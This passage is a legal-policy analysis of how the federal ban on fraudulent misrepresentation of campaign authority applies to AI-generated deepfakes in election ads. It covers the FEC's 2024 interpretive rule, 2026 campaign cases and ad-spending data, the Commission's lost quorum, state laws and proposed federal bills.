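In August 2024, the three Republican commissioners proposed closing the petition with a notice adopting Cooksey's position. Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor (2024), in *REG 2023-02 (Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads)*, wrote that the Commission lacked authority to adopt the rule and that messages fabricating an opponent's statements "generally do not violate the law" if they carry a proper disclaimer. Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, wanted to proceed with a rule and told Axios (2024) that the Commission's authority was "limited, but it's not nonexistent."

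The Commission never adopted the draft. The agenda in the FEC's *September 19, 2024 open meeting* (2024) shows that the commissioners put it off twice. On September 10, Dickerson and Trainor joined two Democrats, Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, in proposing a shorter notice and an interpretive rule.

The Commission approved both documents on September 19, but its announcement gives no vote counts (FEC, 2024). Bloomberg Law's *AI-Created Political Ad Use Limited by Decades-Old Law, FEC Says* (2024) reports a 5–1 vote for the interpretive rule, with only Weintraub opposed. *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI* (Torchinsky and Roberts, 2024) gives the same count for the notice. It also describes a 3–1 vote, with two abstentions, as a refusal to make a rule. Three votes are too few for the Commission to act, so that vote was probably a failed attempt to adopt the Republicans' earlier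 draft.

The interpretive rule, published in the Federal Register a week later, establishes that the Commission considers the statute "technology neutral," so a person can violate it with AI, a forged signature, an altered photograph or any other means. There was little dispute about this, and even Cooksey accepted that AI content violates the law if it fakes campaign authority.

The rule does not settle whether depicting an opponent counts as acting for the opponent. The Commission wrote that the question is whether someone "fraudulently holds himself or herself out" as acting for another candidate or party. That phrase somewhat supports Cooksey's reading, because it concerns what people claim about themselves. But the rule does not apply it to a deepfake of an opponent, and the commissioners left out the Republicans' sentence about fabricated statements and the claim that the Commission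 lacked authority. In the notice, the FEC's *Artificial Intelligence in Campaign Ads* (2024), they wrote only that they would apply the statute to particular technologies case by case.

Interested groups read the result differently. *In Compliance* (2024), a newsletter from Holtzman Vogel, a law firm that had opposed the petition, reported that the Commission had kept its existing interpretation and rejected a ban on deepfakes. SIIA, a software industry association, welcomed the rule as confirmation that the statute applies to deceptive AI-generated campaign ads. Each account describes part of what happened, but neither answers the question about Jones's television ad.

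The Commission also stated that the rule creates no rights or duties and does not bind the public or the Commission itself. Future commissioners could therefore adopt either reading in a case without first repealing the rule.

Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*, called the interpretive rule an "important and bipartisan step" that gave clarity before the 2024 election. They also said it was a small part of what was needed and hoped Congress would pass broader laws. Weintraub was less satisfied and argued in her own statement, according to The Regulatory Review's summary, that the Commission could have finished a rule before the election if it had moved faster. She accepted that the statute was limited, but thought the Commission could at least have explained how to identify fraudulent misrepresentation,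 what effect disclaimers have and whether a deepfake must be "deliberately deceptive" to break the law.

Public Citizen was angrier, and its co-president, Robert Weissman, said in *FEC Inaction Betrays its Mission, Leaves Elections Vulnerable* that the Commission had "punted on a simple request." He wanted a clear rule because it could deter campaigns from using deepfakes. A case-by-case approach gives them much less warning. According to Cooksey, the Commission had not yet faced an enforcement case or a request for an advisory opinion involving AI when it chose that approach.

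## Which deepfakes does the statute miss on any reading?

Subsection (a) of section 30124 binds only federal candidates, their employees and their agents. Many damaging deepfakes published by anyone else would therefore remain legal under the section, even if the Commission adopted Public Citizen's reading in full and counted any realistic fake of an opponent's words as speaking "for" the opponent.

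### One fake video, five publishers

Take again the fake video in which Smith promises to cut Social Security, and suppose it has no AI disclosure.

If Jones's campaign publishes it, the broad reading makes it illegal. Derrick Van Orden, a Republican congressman from Wisconsin, did something similar in August 2026. He posted an AI-generated video of his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, in which she appeared to say she wanted to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible," according to Walker's *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (2026). When Cooke's lawyers sent him a cease-and-desist letter, he replied with an AI-generated video of a duck yelling "cease and desist." Van Orden was a federal candidate, and the invented words were damaging, but he could still argue that he had no intent to deceive because nobody would believe a candidate had said such a thing.

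Public Citizen's proposed rule also exempts content with a clear AI disclosure, so candidates would still have a safe way to use deepfakes. In the 2026 Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign distributed an ad in which a fake version of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, rewrites the Book of Genesis. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) reported that the ad puts Talarico's real remarks in an invented scene and that an AI notice appears after 20 seconds. That may be too late to count as clear. A campaign that showed the notice from the start would have a much stronger claim to the exemption.

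A consultant who acts alone is harder to classify. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received a robocall in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, had recently worked for Dean Phillips, a congressman running against Biden. Kramer said he had acted on his own to draw attention to the dangers of AI, and Phillips's campaign denied knowing about the call.

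This call was a much clearer case of impersonation than a television ad containing a deepfake. Listeners heard Biden's voice, and the caller ID showed the number of a prominent Biden supporter. In its 2002 explanation, the Commission treated attempts to suppress votes as damaging, so the call would probably count as misrepresentation even on Cooksey's narrow reading.

It is unclear whether Kramer was Phillips's agent. Subsection (a) does not require an agent to be following the candidate's instructions, so it arguably covers everything a campaign worker does. But a contractor is normally an agent only for the job the client hired him to do, and Kramer's job was to help Phillips get on the ballot in other states. The Commission's rules on coordinated spending similarly define agents by their actual authority to do particular things for a candidate. Those rules do not govern section 30124,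 but if the Commission took the same approach, subsection (a) would probably not cover Kramer. On either view, it would not cover a consultant with no federal candidate as a client.

Kramer faced action under other laws. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) fined him $6 million over the false caller ID, and a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of state criminal charges in 2025. The FCC also ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the federal robocall law, which makes such calls illegal without prior consent, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024). None of this applies to a video posted online.

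A party committee is not a candidate, so subsection (a) covers it only when it acts as a candidate's agent. In October 2025, during a government shutdown, the National Republican Senatorial Committee posted a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, saying "every day gets better for us." Schumer had actually said those words to a news outlet, and a small label in the corner of the video disclosed the use of AI. His seat was not up for election until 2028, so he had no obvious opponent for whom the committee could have been acting.

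The statute might cover a party's video if a candidate asked for it. The 1992 Idaho postcard came from a party committee, but LaRocco's opponent had approved it.

A super PAC that acts independently of a candidate is not the candidate's agent. The Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026) describes a six-figure ad campaign in the same Texas Senate race by Citizens for Sanity, a Republican group. It featured a deepfake of Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "Favorite Things." Few viewers would have thought the performance was real, so the ad probably would not meet the intent-to-deceive requirement either. But subsection (a) would not stop the group from using a believable fake confession instead. FECA's disclaimer rules appear to apply to AI-generated ads, as CRS notes, but they do not require ads to disclose the use of AI.

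The statute also doesn't stop an anonymous user with no link to a campaign from posting the video. But the user might secretly work for Jones, and a complaint about an unknown account may contain little to persuade four commissioners to open an investigation. Even the FBI failed to identify the senders in the Tauscher case.

### Adding a request for money

If the fake Smith ended by asking viewers to donate to his campaign, any of the five publishers who meant to deceive donors would be breaking the law, because subsection (b) binds everyone.

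| Who publishes the video | No request for money, on the broadest reading of subsection (a) | The fake Smith asks for donations |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's campaign | Illegal, unless a clear AI disclosure exempts it | Illegal |
| A consultant acting alone | Legal, unless the consultant still counts as a candidate's agent | Illegal |
| A party committee | Legal, unless it acts as a candidate's agent | Illegal |
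| A super PAC | Legal, unless it acts as a candidate's agent | Illegal |
| An anonymous user | Legal, unless the user is a candidate, employee or agent | Illegal |

A super PAC might instead play Smith's fake promise and then ask in its own name for money to help defeat him. On the usual reading, subsection (b) would not apply because donors would know who was asking. But subsection (b) uses the same phrase, "for or on behalf of," as subsection (a). If a deepfake of Smith counts as speaking "for" him, the super PAC has arguably misrepresented itself as speaking for Smith in order to raise money, so asking for donations could make an otherwise legal deepfake illegal.

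Public Citizen's petition did not ask for this reading, which would greatly extend a law that Congress wrote to stop fake fundraisers. *Novacek* and *Prall* involved false claims of authority, not honest fundraisers who used false content. Still, anyone who defends the broad reading of subsection (a) has to explain why the same words would mean something narrower in subsection (b).

### How much AI advertising falls in the gap?

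The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political advertising, counted AI-generated and AI-enhanced ads throughout the 2026 campaign. Its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) identified 33 ads and $19.7 million in spending by late May. Its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 164 ads and just under $80 million by early September. The October total was 220 ads and more than $137 million, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). For the whole 2024 cycle, the project had found less than $50,000 in spending on such ads.

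*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), published after the election, gives the journalism institute Poynter's final figure for this spending. Even $187 million is less than 2% of the more than $10 billion that the tracking firm AdImpact estimated for all campaign advertising.

Most of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. The share with a disclosure was 48% in May, 31% in September and 27% in October. The method may explain part of the fall, because the researchers found some ads by searching for disclosures and their coders had only just begun reviewing ads in May. In the September release, unlabeled ads accounted for 69% of the ads and 78% of the spending.

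Measuring the gap in subsection (a) would require knowing how much of this money came from candidates, parties and outside groups each. The May and September releases divide the ads only by political leaning, and the published accounts of the October and November totals also give only a partisan split. The September release, for example, counts Republican candidates and pro-Republican groups together, as sponsors of 80% of the ads.

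Figures for all political ads are a rough substitute for figures on AI ads. Outside groups accounted for more than 60% of ad spending in federal contests up to May 10, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Nearly 30 percent of ad spending to-date is via streaming*. Their share in the Texas Senate race was 82.5% between September 8 and 27, according to the project's *2026 Elections* (2026), and Paxton's own campaign spent almost nothing. If AI ads followed the same pattern, subsection (a) would miss most of the money behind them in federal races.

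They may not follow it. AI makes ads cheaper, which could matter more to a poor campaign than to a rich super PAC. The count also includes races for governor and harmless uses of AI as well as deepfakes. A free post such as Van Orden's adds nothing to a spending total, however many people see it. The figures show that AI advertising grew very quickly, but not how much of it was deceptive or how much came from people the statute binds.

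### Enforcement without a quorum

The Commission could not have opened a case against even the clearest violation during the 2026 campaign. It lost its quorum at the end of April 2025, after two Republican commissioners resigned and President Trump fired Ellen Weintraub. By then, the case-by-case approach to AI that it chose in September 2024 had been in effect for about seven months. Trey Trainor's later resignation left only two members, the Democrats Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum. Without a quorum, the Commission also could not issue advisory opinions, so campaigns could not ask it whether a planned deepfake was legal.

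By December 2026 the Commission had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, according to Greenwood's *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (2026). About a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. The limit is less urgent for deepfakes because most of them are recent. It runs until January 2029 for the Biden robocall and until August 2031 for Van Orden's post. But new complaints add to the backlog while the agency is losing experienced staff, and the HC4President case moved slowly even though the Commission had a quorum for most of the time it was pending.

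Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, to the FEC in February 2026. The Senate Rules Committee advanced them on a party-line vote on December 1, according to Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026). The full Senate was due to vote on the evening of December 7 on a group of more than 100 nominees that included both. Issue One, a political reform group, described both as confirmed in *Federal Election Commission Back in Business After 19 Months*, but it released that statement before the vote.

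If the Senate confirms both nominees, the Commission will have four members, two from each party. As in 2018, any one commissioner could then block a case, including one that depends on the broad reading of subsection (a).

FECA provides two ways around an inactive Commission, though neither changes who has to obey the statute. First, if the Commission does not act on a complaint within 120 days, the complainant can ask a federal court to order it to act. If the Commission then ignores the order for 30 days, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly. This process is far too slow to stop a deepfake in the last weeks of a campaign. Second, the Justice Department can prosecute knowing and willful violations without waiting for the Commission. FECA's usual minimum dollar amounts for criminal cases do not apply to section 30124, so prosecutors could in principle charge a candidate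 over a free post.

### State laws and warning letters

Targets of deepfakes have mostly sought remedies outside section 30124. Walker reported in October 2026 that about 31 states regulated political deepfakes and that at least 28 of them required AI disclosures. These laws can cover state races, which section 30124 does not. In Texas, for example, state representative Vikki Goodwin filed a criminal complaint against her opponent, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, over AI-generated ads that showed her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas." Patrick's campaign called the video "obvious parody" and later removed the ads.

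State laws can also be narrow. The Texas ban applies only within 30 days of an election, and in the dispute Goodwin had to argue that the period should be counted back from the start of early voting. North Carolina had no law against AI in campaign ads, so state senate candidate Jessica Bichler sent her opponent a cease-and-desist letter, as Cooke did in Wisconsin. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the lack of AI disclosure in many ads to this patchwork of state laws.

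### Proposed changes to federal law

In several sets of legislative recommendations, the Commission asked Congress to extend section 30124's ban on misrepresenting campaign authority to all persons and to remove the requirement that the matter be "damaging." The ban would then have applied to Kramer regardless of his relationship with Phillips, and to a super PAC or an anonymous user who posed as Smith's campaign.

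This change would extend the law to more people, but it would not settle the dispute over what counts as posing. A super PAC could run the fake Social Security promise as a television ad with an accurate disclaimer, and on Cooksey's reading it still would not have claimed to speak for Smith.

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, by contrast, would add a separate ban to FECA on knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated audio or video of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. It would apply to any person or organization, whoever they claimed to be, with exceptions for parody, satire and news coverage. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the bill with other sponsors in 2023, and its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025.

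On its face, the bill would therefore cover the fake promise from all five publishers. It would also let the candidate in the deepfake sue for damages and for an order against its distribution, without waiting for four commissioners to agree. A court order would still do little against an anonymous user nobody could identify.

Other bills would require AI disclosures instead of banning deepfakes. The Senate Rules Committee approved one of them, S. 3875, in May 2024. It would have let Jones's campaign and a super PAC run the fake promise if they labeled it. How many ads such a law covers depends on how it defines a political ad. As CRS points out, federal campaign finance law generally does not regulate ads that discuss issues without calling for a candidate's election or defeat, so Congress would have to go beyond the usual categories to cover them.

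Congress had not passed any of these proposals by October 2026, when Walker reported that there was still no federal standard for campaign deepfakes. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

The main objection to a wider ban is that it would burden protected speech, and public support would not make it constitutional. In an October 2026 poll that Greenwood cites, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. But in *Kohls v. Bonta*, a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law against deceptive election deepfakes in October 2024, after the maker of a parody video about Kamala Harris sued. The law had separate provisions for parody but required creators to label it.

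This objection is strongest against a ban on false content, such as the Klobuchar bill, because courts would have to decide which fakes were deceptive and which were satire. It is weaker against the Commission's proposal, since posing as someone else's campaign is closer to ordinary fraud. But people who run parody accounts in a politician's name could still face federal complaints under that proposal. They could defend themselves by showing they did not intend to deceive anyone, but might first have to hire a lawyer and answer the complaint.
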